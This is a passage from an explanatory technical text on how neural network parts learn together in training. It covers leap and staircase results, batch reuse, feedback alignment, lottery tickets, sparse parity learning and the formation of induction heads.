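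The sum is easy to learn because its terms form a staircase. The term z₁ gives the weight on the first input an ordinary gradient from the start. Once that weight has grown, the term z₁z₂ gives the second weight an ordinary gradient too, and the third follows in the same way. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each brings in at most one new input. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has this property, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ doesn't, because z₃z₄ brings in two new inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that, in their setting, the property is necessary for learning with order d examples, and sufficient except in a few degenerate cases where symmetries cancel the signal.

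This makes precise the eye story from Nanda's list of explanations. In these terms, ordinary text may give the induction circuit a low first step, but Nanda's random number sequences do not.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets whose terms can bring in several new inputs at once. The leap of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, under the best possible ordering of the terms. They conjectured that online SGD needs on the order of d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. A product of six inputs has leap 6 and would need about d⁵ steps. Adding the product of the first three inputs to the target lowers the leap to 3 and the number of steps to about d². At d = 1,000, this reduces the number of steps from about 10¹⁵ to about a million.

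The initial gradients are correspondingly tiny. For a bare product of k inputs, the gradient's correlation is about d^(−(k−1)/2) with each relevant input and about d^(−(k+1)/2) with each irrelevant one. With four inputs and d = 10,000, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient favors the relevant inputs by a factor of ten thousand, but it is so small that noise hides it for a very long time.

In their experiment, a small network learned a target equal to z₁ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, with d = 100. It learned the four terms one after another, and the loss stayed nearly flat before each drop. These flat periods lasted roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, or a hundred, a million, a million and a hundred million, which matches the prediction for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

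The proof covers only Gaussian inputs and a procedure that trains the two layers in separate stages and limits the size of the weights. It shows alignment only for units whose starting weights have a suitable combination of signs, so chance still decides which units align. Abbe and colleagues also recount an earlier theorem on two-layer networks and targets with ±1 inputs. It shows that if no unit starts with a significant correlation with the target, gradient descent with added noise cannot amplify the correlation to a useful size. In that setting, a nonzero starting overlap is therefore necessary but can be too small to help.

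### Training on the same examples twice

All of these requirements assume that training uses each example once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that many of them fall sharply when training reuses a batch. For a wide class of targets, two steps on a single batch of size proportional to d are enough to give the network a substantial overlap, whatever the information exponent or the leap.

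For a single unit, the gradient from one example is a multiple of that example's input, so after one step the unit's weights contain a small copy of every input in the batch, scaled by its correct answer. On the second pass over the batch, the unit responds strongly to each input through that input's copy in its weights. Its response now depends on the answer, even though its weights still have no overlap with the hidden direction. The second update therefore involves some function of the answer instead of just the answer itself.

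For the target y = x³ − 3x, the average of x times y is 0, so fresh examples give no direct signal. But the average of x times y³ is 324, so an update that contains y³ points toward the hidden direction. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, Dandi and colleagues found that a unit trained on the cubic target clearly overlapped with the hidden direction after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch.

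Some targets remain hard because no function of the output y correlates with any single relevant input. With y = x², every function of y has the same value at x and −x, so its average product with x is zero. With y = z₁z₂z₃, flipping the signs of z₁ and z₂ together leaves y unchanged, so no function of y can correlate with z₁ alone, and the same goes for the other two inputs. Dandi and colleagues proved that for targets whose relevant directions are all hard in this sense, no fixed number of steps on a batch of size proportional to d is enough.

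Their result disproved a conjecture from the 2023 leap work that reuse could lower the number of examples needed only to about d^(leap/2). Later in 2024, Lee, Oko and colleagues proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that an SGD method with reused minibatches learns any polynomial of one hidden direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The information exponent thus measures how hard a task is for one particular way of using data, and d^(k−1) scaling alone doesn't show that a barrier is prohibitive in practice.

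It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. Language models see much of their training text only once, but text contains many near-copies of the same sentence. Dandi and colleagues expect similar examples to act like repeated ones, so even a single pass would benefit. Their argument for this is heuristic, and their proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs.

### What a random partner can pass back

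A random partner can be more useful than the K-part model predicts if it is a layer that turns the part's output into the final answer. In that model, the signal to each part is proportional to how well its partners already work, so a random partner looks almost useless. Ordinary training computes the signal for a lower layer by passing the error back through the weights of the layers above it, and neuroscientists doubted that real neurons could do this. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) passed the error back through fixed random weights instead, so the lower layer's signal initially had nothing to do with how the upper layer used its output. The networks still learned, and classified handwritten digits about as well as ordinary ones. They named the effect feedback alignment because the upper layer's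 weights gradually came into rough agreement with the random ones.

The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose we replace the push on a, which was b(1 − ab), with β(1 − ab), where β is a fixed number, and leave the push on b unchanged. Both weights start at zero, where ordinary gradient descent never moves. With β = 0.5, a rises immediately and pushes b up, and both end at 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the product ab reaches one half after about 190 steps. With β = −0.5, a falls, b follows, and both end at −1, which works equally well because the product is still 1. A random β can have either sign because b adapts to a.

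In ordinary training, the signal instead passes through the real weights of the layer above. But these weights are random at first and change slowly, so the early phase resembles feedback alignment. A lower layer can change in a way that improves the output through the current random weights above it, and the upper layer can then adjust to that change. This explains why networks with ordinary-sized random weights often start learning immediately, even though each layer is useless without the others.

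Chance correlation helps less when a part's output is useful only in combination with other parts. No random upper layer gives a unit a direct signal for x³ − 3x, because the average gradient on the unit's overlap m is still zero at m = 0. The induction circuit is probably closer to this case. Its later head compares the previous-token label with a query instead of passing it on to the output, so a random later head gives little signal about which label would be useful.

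### Are useful parts there from the start?

If a network starts with only faint overlaps, training has to create its components. On a strong reading, Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which inspired Nanda's favoured explanation, seems to suggest instead that useful components already exist at the start and training only selects them.

The strong reading has some support. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that closely matches a given target network without any training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) got about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* by choosing which random weights to remove and leaving the rest at their initial values.

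Choosing which connections to remove from a random network is a powerful form of training. Suppose that two units have four connections between them, with weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Keeping some and removing the others can give a total weight of any multiple of ⅛ up to 1⅞, so with enough connections one can make nearly any circuit by removal alone. It would be odd to say that all these circuits were already there. Gradient descent also doesn't select connections this way. Before the removal, the rest of the network drowns out the subnetwork, and its units may show no correlation with the answer that a gradient could strengthen. Very simple features, such as edge detectors, may well exist at random initialisation, but a ready-made dog detector is much less plausible, since the number of possible circuits grows exponentially with their size.

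The faint-correlation reading has better support as an account of training. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, separates the hypothesis that winning subnetworks exist from the conjecture that gradient descent selects them, and proposes a mechanism for the selection. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a unit's strength (the length of its incoming weight vector times that of its outgoing one) initially grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine between its incoming weights and the direction the task favors. Suppose one unit has a fixed cosine of 0.12 and another a fixed cosine of 0.03. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about threefold. The strongest units then reduce the error, which shrinks the gradient for the others. In practice the cosines also change, because units turn towards the favored direction as they grow.

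Pinson tested this on networks with 250 hidden units that sorted small greyscale photographs into two groups. With small starting weights, alignment at initialisation largely predicted which units would end up strongest. With conventional starting weights, the initial plateau disappeared and the exponential growth was less clear, though early alignment still correlated with final strength. The pattern weakened further with ten times as many photographs. These results fit Nanda's picture of training amplifying weak partial circuits, but they concern single units in small networks. In a pair of attention heads, both heads have to outgrow their competitors, and each one's success depends on the other's.

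Results from larger networks cast further doubt on the idea that useful subnetworks exist before training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found that in large image classifiers, subnetworks that could reach full accuracy when trained alone appeared only after a short period of training, whereas on small tasks they were present at initialisation.

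### Does high dimension guarantee a way down?

The downhill claim concerns points where the gradient is zero. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gave its best-known form. The loss at such a point curves up or down along each of many independent directions, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up along all of them. If each curvature were a coin toss, the chance of this for 1,000 directions would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The paper made a more careful argument, based on the statistical physics of random functions. It predicted that zero-gradient points with a high loss are nearly always saddles, and that local minima tend to have a loss close to the lowest possible. In its experiments on small networks, zero-gradient points with higher loss had more downward directions, which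 fits this prediction.

The argument changed how researchers thought about plateaus, but it implies much less than it seems to, because a saddle can be extremely slow to leave. In phase retrieval, Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated that the curvature at zero overlap is zero in every direction except one, which points to the answer. They compare the landscape to a flat golf course with a single hole. A random start lies closer to this saddle as d grows, so high dimension guarantees a way down but also makes it harder to find.

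With three parts, the loss ½(1 − abc)² has no slope or curvature in any direction at a = b = c = 0, but raising all three weights together lowers it. So counting the upward and downward curvatures at that point can't show whether the loss can be lowered from there.

The direction that lowers the loss may also be unrelated to the circuit in question. A language model near a saddle can lower its loss by learning common word pairs, without necessarily getting any closer to an induction circuit.

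The coin tosses are also far from independent in a network, because its units have the same form and often do the same job. For example, in the earlier model with a penalty on each weight, the point where all weights are zero remains a local minimum even with 10,000 interchangeable pairs of weights (20,000 dimensions). The section on cases where the gradient pushes back describes how weight decay can create minima of this kind in deeper networks.

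Bad minima also exist without any added penalty. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Safran and Shamir trained a network of ReLU units to imitate a target network of the same size with perpendicular weight vectors, so a perfect solution existed. They proved, with the help of a computer, that for 6 to 20 units the loss also has local minima that are not perfect solutions, however high the dimension of the input. Gradient descent from random starts often ended in one, and more often as the networks grew. Making the trained network slightly larger than its target greatly reduced the problem. So besides improving the best starting overlap, spare units can open a way out of what would otherwise be a minimum.

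## Sparse parity, where the weak signal can be calculated

Computer scientists call the product of a few inputs sparse parity, and it has its own literature. The last section used it as the harshest case of a task without intermediate credit. It suits the question of missing partners unusually well, because one can calculate the gradient on each part at the start of training, predict how much data that part needs, and then train ordinary networks to see whether they learn with that much data.

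### Why a partly right guess earns nothing

Each input is a list of n signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of the signs in k of the n positions, and the learner isn't told which k.

Suppose n is 50, k is 3 and the hidden positions are 4, 17 and 31. A learner who has worked out that positions 4 and 17 matter might predict the product of those two signs. This prediction equals the label whenever the sign at position 31 is +1, so it is right half of the time. The product of the signs at three wrong positions is also right half of the time, and so is the product at the correct three plus one extra. Of the 19,600 possible sets of three positions, 19,599 are right exactly half of the time, so their accuracy doesn't show which of them are close to the correct set.

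The data still contain the answer. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so about fifteen examples leave only one or two possible sets. If every label is correct, there is a faster method than checking each set. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve systems of linear equations, finds the hidden positions from about n examples using arithmetic modulo 2. It fails when some labels are wrong. Researchers believe that with even a small share of wrong labels, any method needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Some cryptographic schemes depend on this being true.

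In a network trained on sparse parity by gradient descent, the weight on each relevant input is a component, and the weights on the other relevant inputs are its partners.

### The gradient on a single neuron

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, begin with one ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1. They use the correlation loss, which is minus the label times the output. The push on the weight at position i is then the average, over all inputs, of

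label × (sign at position i) × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if it isn't)

If position i is relevant, its sign already occurs in the label. A sign times itself is 1, so multiplying the label by the sign at i leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant signs. If position i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and the product has k + 1 signs. So the push on a weight is the correlation between the neuron being active and a product of signs, and that product is two signs shorter for a relevant position.

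With all weights at 1, the neuron is active when most signs are positive, so it computes a majority vote. A majority vote correlates weakly with products of a few signs and much more weakly with longer products, so the relevant weights get larger gradients. The correlation between a function and a product of inputs is called a Fourier coefficient. Barak and colleagues define the Fourier gap as the difference in size between the coefficients for relevant positions and the smaller ones for irrelevant positions. For a majority vote, the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2).

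The coefficients of a majority vote have an exact formula, so we can calculate the gradient for a small case. With n = 51 and k = 4, the average gradient is about 0.00115 in magnitude on each relevant weight and about 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. The relevant gradients are about sixteen times larger, but a single example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the average, so the random error after N examples is about 0.7/√N. Reliably identifying the four relevant weights therefore takes several million examples.

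As a general rule, learning takes about 1/gap² examples, or n^(k−1). This rule gets the growth right, but for n = 51 and k = 4 it gives only 130,000, so the constants it leaves out can matter a good deal.

| Inputs n | Relevant inputs k | Possible sets | Examples that contain the answer | Fourier gap | Examples needed to see the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | about 14 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
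| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | about 15 | 0.006 | 27,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | about 26 | 0.0001 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | about 78 | 10^−13.5 | 10²⁷ |

At a billion examples per second, the case in the last row would take about 30 billion years. The gradient does differ between the ten relevant inputs and the rest, but nobody could measure it precisely enough to detect the difference.

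The first row needs a qualification. When k is odd, the product of the other k − 1 relevant signs has an even number of factors, so flipping every input leaves it unchanged but reverses the majority vote. If n is also odd, the correlation between the two is exactly zero. The same holds for the irrelevant positions, so every weight has a zero gradient. Adding a constant (a bias) to the neuron's sum breaks the symmetry. If the bias places the threshold one standard deviation from the middle, the push on each relevant weight for n = 51 and k = 3 is about 0.005, a quarter of the figure in the table. Detecting it would take tens of thousands of examples.

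Barak and colleagues used this calculation to prove that SGD learns sparse parity in a two-layer ReLU network, for even k and large odd n. The starting weights are random signs, and the first batch has on the order of n^k examples. The first step replaces the starting weights with the measured gradient, so the relevant inputs stand out immediately. After that, only the output layer changes. The number of units needed grows roughly as 2^k and doesn't depend on n, because a unit is useful only if its starting signs agree at all k relevant positions. For k = 10, about one unit in 500 meets this condition.

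Networks aren't trained this way in practice, and Barak and colleagues left a proof for ordinary small batches as an open problem. They computed the exact gaps for other starting weights in small cases. With n = 15 and Gaussian or uniform random weights, the gap was often comparable to that of a majority vote. In a neuron with a sine activation, the gap also grew during training, which their theory doesn't explain. This growth fits the loop that Nanda proposed, in which improvement in one part strengthens the gradient on the others.

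### A network that multiplies its parts

Barak and colleagues simplified the network further so that they could follow the whole of training exactly. The inputs are split into k equal blocks, with one relevant position in each. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and outputs the product of the k sums. With the correlation loss, the average push on every irrelevant weight is zero, and the average push on each relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks.

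This is an exact case of a component whose partners are weak. The relevant weights follow the growth law of the K-part model in the previous section, except that the correlation loss keeps falling as the output grows, so the weights never converge.

In the simplest version of the proof, the starting weights are all +1 or −1, so a relevant weight starts out the same size as the others. But in a block of 100, the other 99 inputs contribute a random total of about 10 in size, much more than the relevant input does. With four blocks of 100 and the four relevant weights starting at 1, that growth law implies that each relevant weight has to reach about 4.9 before the error falls from 50% to 49%. This takes about 96% of the time needed for perfect accuracy.

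A weight that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its cube takes half a unit of time to become very large, and 23/24 of that time passes before it reaches 4.9. With blocks of 10,000, the share of time spent above 49% error rises to 99.96%. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more blocks, this share approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

As in the two-weight model, the signs of the starting weights matter. When all weights start at exactly +1 or −1, the product of the relevant ones is negative half of the time, and the weights then shrink towards zero together and stay there. So the guarantee that Barak and colleagues proved for SGD on this network covers half of the starts. It holds for any batch size, even a single example, but the bound is about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, and the proof assumes a learning rate adjusted to the weights at each step.

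### Ordinary networks on the same task

Barak and colleagues then trained networks that no proof covers. They tested n of 10, 20 and 30, k of 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. The fifteen architectures included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 units, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped responses, and a network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each training step used fresh examples. For each combination, they ran 25 trials and tried up to four learning rates.

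In every combination, at least five of the 25 trials reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps for at least one learning rate, which is a lenient criterion. Two-layer networks with the minimum of k units, and a small transformer, were less reliable and needed batches of 16 or more. The transformer also needed Adam instead of plain SGD. In nearly all the architectures, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly. The exceptions were wide networks whose units raise their input to the k-th power, where the error fell steadily from the start.

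Success within 100,000 steps doesn't rule out that SGD wandered at random until it found the right set. With n = 30 and k = 4 there are only 27,405 possible sets, so a program that tried one random set per step would usually finish in time too. Barak and colleagues give four observations against the random search explanation.

The time to success grew as a power of n, with an exponent that rose with k. Random wandering among weight settings should take time exponential in n, because the probability that a random setting is close to the solution shrinks exponentially as n grows. The power-law growth is therefore good evidence against wandering in weight space. It doesn't rule out a search through sets of k positions, since the number of sets also grows as n^k.

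The distribution of finishing times is evidence against that kind of search. If a program drew one of the 19,600 sets at random at each step, about 50 runs in a million would succeed on the first draw, and early finishes would be more common than late ones. Among a million training runs, Barak and colleagues found none that finished far ahead of the typical run, though some took much longer.

They also trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random batches. The loss curves were nearly the same each time, but changing the starting weights considerably changed the time to success. If SGD were finding the answer by chance, the batches should have mattered most, because they supply the randomness during training.

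Finally, the power law broke down for larger n, where the exponent got worse. This is evidence against a random search through sets, which would keep the same exponent. Barak and colleagues suspect that at a fixed learning rate the weights drift away from their starting values before enough examples have accumulated to reveal the relevant positions, so the gradient is no longer the one in the calculation. The worse exponent also means that extrapolating from small n underestimates how much training larger n needs.

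The weights give more direct evidence. Those on the relevant inputs grew while the loss was flat, and the loss began to fall only once they exceeded all the others. The largest change in any weight from its starting value also grew in a clearly different way than it did in training on random labels. Larger circuits may behave differently, and the section on plateaus compares steady drift with rare jumps in them.

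With n = 50 and k = 3, a network of 100 units found the relevant inputs even when Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random. Flipping that many labels shrinks the average gradient to a fiftieth of its size, so the number of examples needed should rise by a factor of about 2,500, and training did take much longer. Averaging a weak signal over many examples still works with noisy labels, but Gaussian elimination fails, so the networks can't have been imitating it.

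### What width and depth contribute

Barak and colleagues tested widths from 1 to 3 million units with k = 3 and n of 30, 40 and 50, running each setting 1,000 times. The time to success stopped improving at large widths, and the speedup was far from proportional to the number of units. A proportional speedup would be expected if each unit were an independent chance at success. Extra units mainly prevented the very slow runs. This agrees with the previous section, where more units raised the best starting overlap only slightly.

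Adding depth, unlike adding width, gives a layer another layer to work with. Since (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂ when both inputs are ±1, a layer of units that square their input can produce products of two inputs, and a second such layer can multiply two of those products to get a parity of four. Suppose we train the first layer by itself on a parity of four. The gradient on its weights is the correlation between the label and a product of at most two inputs, which is exactly zero, so more data wouldn't help.

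When both layers are trained together, the gradient on the first layer passes back through the second, which multiplies in further inputs, so the correlation no longer has to be zero even though the second layer is still random. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, such networks learned parities of up to four inputs among 30 in all ten trials, within 20,000 steps. With one more squaring layer, they learned parities of up to six inputs, again in every trial, within 50,000 steps. The first layer gets no gradient here without a second layer, but even a random second layer gives it a weak gradient that is enough to learn from. Training one layer at a time, as some researchers have proposed, would therefore fail completely on this problem, while training both together is only slow.

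Training with a random partner network is still much worse than training with a working one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) measured the difference in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, using a parity task built from images. Each input consisted of k small images of a line that sloped either up or down, and the label was the product of the k slopes, written as +1 or −1. One network scored each image, and a second network combined the scores. In one version, training used only the final label. In the other, the scoring network was also trained on the correct slope of each image, so it could learn without a working partner.

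The version with the extra labels did better after 2,500 steps than the version trained on the final label alone did after 20,000, and the difference grew rapidly with k. For large enough k, the final-label version made no progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced the difference to that version's gradients, which were noisier and carried less information about the slopes.

### A limit on methods that work with averages

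For a large class of methods, a lower bound on the work required rules out getting a stronger signal from a better network. In the statistical query model, a learner has no access to individual examples. It queries the average of some function of the input and the label, and receives the answer with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent fits this model when its gradients have limited accuracy, because each component of the gradient is such an average.

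The bound follows from the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. Any bounded function of the input can correlate noticeably, by more than τ, with at most about 1/τ² of them. A query therefore tests at most about 1/τ² candidate sets at a time, and to find the right one with T queries, a learner needs

T/τ² ≥ (a constant) × n^k

For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10²³ candidate sets. If τ is 0.001, each query takes about a million examples and tests about a million sets, so the learner needs about 10¹⁷ queries.

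The gradient on a single neuron nearly reaches this limit. It consists of n averages, one for each weight, and identifying the relevant positions requires an accuracy of about n^(−(k−1)/2). With T = n and 1/τ² = n^(k−1), the product is n^k. So ordinary training starts with about as much information as any method based on averages could extract for the same effort. Later work, reviewed by Abbe and colleagues in their 2024 study of nearly full parities, proved that SGD on two-layer networks learns a parity of fixed size k from about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The leap conjecture in the previous section predicts the same scaling for a target with leap k.

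The bound doesn't apply to methods that use individual examples exactly, such as Gaussian elimination, and it doesn't strictly cover SGD with very small batches. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that SGD with very small batches can learn parities of any size in polynomial time from specially constructed starting weights that don't depend on which parity is being learned. Networks with ordinary random starting weights don't behave this way in any of the experiments here.

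### Parities with many inputs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also studied parities where each input is relevant with probability one half, so that about half of the inputs matter. They trained a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any such parity. As the number of inputs grew, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and at around 30 inputs the network did no better than chance. Barak and colleagues succeeded with 30 inputs, but only 4 of them were relevant. There are 27,405 possible sets of 4 relevant inputs among 30, compared with 155 million sets of 15.

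The explanation from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns how much the gradient depends on which parity is the target. With the network's weights fixed, each of the 2^n possible parities gives an average gradient. If these gradients are nearly identical, a step along any of them carries almost no information about the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most G²/2^n, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. This bound is about 10^−9 G² for 30 inputs and 10^−30 G² for 100.

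The proof holds for any network at any point in weight space, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help. The gradient contains almost no information about the function the network is supposed to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the failure doesn't seem to involve local minima or saddles.

### When the starting weights have no signal at all

The previous section mentioned a theorem that gradient descent cannot build up a correlation with the target if no unit starts with a significant one. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for fully connected networks. It defines the initial alignment as the squared correlation between the target and a unit's output, averaged over random starting weights, for the unit where this average is largest. An alignment is negligible if it shrinks faster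 than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

They proved that if the alignment is negligible, gradient descent with a little added noise cannot learn the target even slightly better than chance in a polynomial number of steps. This holds for networks of any polynomial size and for any distribution of starting weights, as long as the weights are independent and identically distributed. The added noise represents the limited precision of real gradients.

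The theorem applies only to a padded version of the target, with extra inputs that have no effect on the label. The proof needs the padding because it considers every rearrangement of the inputs. A target with negligible alignment must consist almost entirely of products of many inputs, and with enough irrelevant inputs, two random rearrangements of such a target are almost uncorrelated. The learner then has to distinguish among a huge number of candidates that look alike, as it does with parities.

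For a parity of fixed size k, the alignment is at least of order n^−(k+1), so it isn't negligible and the theorem doesn't rule out learning. But learning can still be impractical. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the lower bound on the alignment is 10^−33, which still counts as noticeable because it is a fixed power of 1/n. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning even the parity that would take 30 billion years.

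In a small experiment with 100 inputs, the same study compared a majority vote with a parity of three inputs. The parity's measured alignment was about a twentieth of the majority vote's. After 100 epochs, the network had learned the majority vote but did poorly on the parity. This failure reflects limited training, since a parity of three inputs is learnable with enough examples.

A parity of all n inputs shows why the padding matters. There is only one such function, so the argument from many candidates doesn't apply. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer ReLU network learns the full parity in a polynomial number of steps if its first-layer weights start as random signs. If they start as Gaussian random numbers and everything else stays the same, gradient descent with a little noise does no better than guessing in any polynomial number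 of steps.

Random signs help because each neuron's sum then determines the label. Each input multiplied by its weight is +1 or −1, so the sum of the n terms can only be n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on down to −n. Each step down means one more negative term, which flips the sign of the product of all the terms. That product equals the label, up to a sign that is fixed for each neuron. A ReLU applied to the sum correlates with the label well enough for a polynomial number of units to learn it. With Gaussian weights, this fails because two inputs with opposite labels can give almost the same sum.

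Abbe and colleagues proved that learning still works if one adds Gaussian noise of order 1/n to the random signs, which moves the sum by much less than the distance between two rungs of the ladder. Noise of a large enough constant size makes the signal in the first layer's gradient exponentially small. They left open where between these two noise levels the change occurs. They measure the signal by comparing the average gradient under the true labels with the gradient under random labels. If the two are almost identical at the start of training, the network does not learn.

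For a fixed k and suitable starting weights, the average gradient distinguishes the relevant inputs from the others at the first step, and a network with unlimited data would follow it to the solution. Training fails in these cases because noise hides the gradient for longer than it is practical to train, not because the gradient pushes the weights away from the relevant inputs.

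## Induction heads, the best documented case of joint formation

Researchers chose sparse parity because a partly correct solution does not lower the loss. The induction circuit appears without anyone designing it into the task, and a partial version lowers the loss slightly, by an amount we can calculate.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at successive points in training. They measured how much each model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. At first, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4 and then stayed there, in models of very different sizes. For the large models, this window covered only 1 to 2% of training.

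Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. Neither happened in a model with one layer.

The timing is less certain for the large models, which have only 15 snapshots each. Olsson and colleagues also mention that the window might be when a model first learns to pass information between layers, which would enable induction heads and many other circuits. In that case the difficulty would be in connecting two layers, whatever their heads do.

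### An untrained head already carries some of the previous token

Suppose a text has 40 different tokens in random order, with A as the 20th and B as the 21st. A then appears again as the 41st token, so the right prediction is B. Suppose also that the untrained first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, as in Nanda's cat example, but leaves out the token's own position for simplicity. At B it averages over 20 tokens, so 5% of what it writes there comes from A. The signal the induction head needs from the first layer is therefore present from the start, at one twentieth of its final strength.

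The induction head has to locate B by its trace of A, but later tokens also carry traces of A. B carries 5%, the token after it carries 4.8%, and the 40th token carries 2.6%. The 20 positions before B carry none. If the induction head also starts with even attention, the gradient on its matching strength is proportional to the gap between B's trace and the average over all 40 positions. The average is 1.8%, so the gap is 3.2 percentage points. With a finished previous-token head, B would carry 100% and the average would be 2.5%, a gap of 97.5 points. The induction head therefore starts with a weak gradient, about one thirtieth of its full size.

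Pairs near the start of the text give a much stronger signal. If A is the first token and B the second, the head at B has only one earlier token to attend to, and the signal is more than 90% of its full size. Averaged over all the pair's possible positions, it is about 9%.

The calculation assumes that the induction head already copies whatever it attends to into the prediction. Without copying, better attention would not change the prediction, so the gradient on matching would be zero. Similarly, on random tokens, sharper attention in the first layer helps only if the induction head uses the result, so the gradient on the previous-token head is proportional to the induction head's matching strength.

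In natural text, a head that fetches the preceding word can improve predictions by itself, so it would receive a gradient of ordinary size whatever the later layers do. The controlled experiments below use tasks in which such a head can't improve predictions alone. The circuit formed in all of them, so it doesn't need the advantage that natural text may provide. These experiments can't show how much that advantage speeds up the circuit's formation in a language model.

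### A small network with the same jump

The most detailed experiments on how the circuit forms come from Singh and colleagues. They trained transformers consisting of only two attention layers with eight heads each. Every training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. After the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the correct answer is 0. An image network with fixed weights turns each picture into a vector.

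The standard version of Singh and colleagues' task has 50 characters with one image each, which gives 78,400 different training sequences. There are five labels, and each sequence pairs them with characters at random, so memorising which label belongs to which character does not help. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) examines when a network memorises and when it uses the context on tasks where memorising does work.

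Random guessing among five labels is right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there for a long time. It had learned to assign equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, which gives a loss of about 0.69. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%, as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The network also solved sequences with characters from a set of 100 it had never seen and with pairs of labels that Singh and colleagues had held back from training.

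During the plateau, the network therefore had a partial solution that copied labels without matching characters. First-layer heads supplied at least part of it. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from those heads to the output, the loss rose at checkpoints before the jump but barely changed by the end of training.

### Supplying some of the steps ready-made

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into five steps:

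1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, its key and the content it will copy (its value) from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

They then clamped some steps, meaning they fixed the results at their ideal values throughout training, and let the network learn the rest. If only one part remains to be learned, its partners are already in place, so the loss should fall smoothly from the start, as in the two-weight model with b fixed at 1. A plateau followed by a jump indicates that at least two parts still have to develop together. For these runs, the researchers focused on the circuit around a single second-layer head.

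| Steps clamped | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | Reading, matching and copying in the second layer | A sharper transition of about 75,000 iterations |
| 5, and the value part of 3 | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
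| 1, 2 and 5, and the value part of 3 | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| 1, 2 and 4, and the query and key parts of 3 | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues concluded from these runs that three subcircuits have to develop together: the previous-token head (steps 1 and 2), the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of labels to the output. The transition remained when they supplied the whole previous-token head and disappeared only when they supplied a second subcircuit as well. Before this work, researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on matching.

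The run with steps 1 and 2 clamped probably makes the task slightly too easy, because Singh and colleagues fed the previous token's content and the current token's own content to the second layer separately. In a normal network, the second layer receives them mixed and must separate them. Clamping all eight first-layer heads to previous-token attention slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

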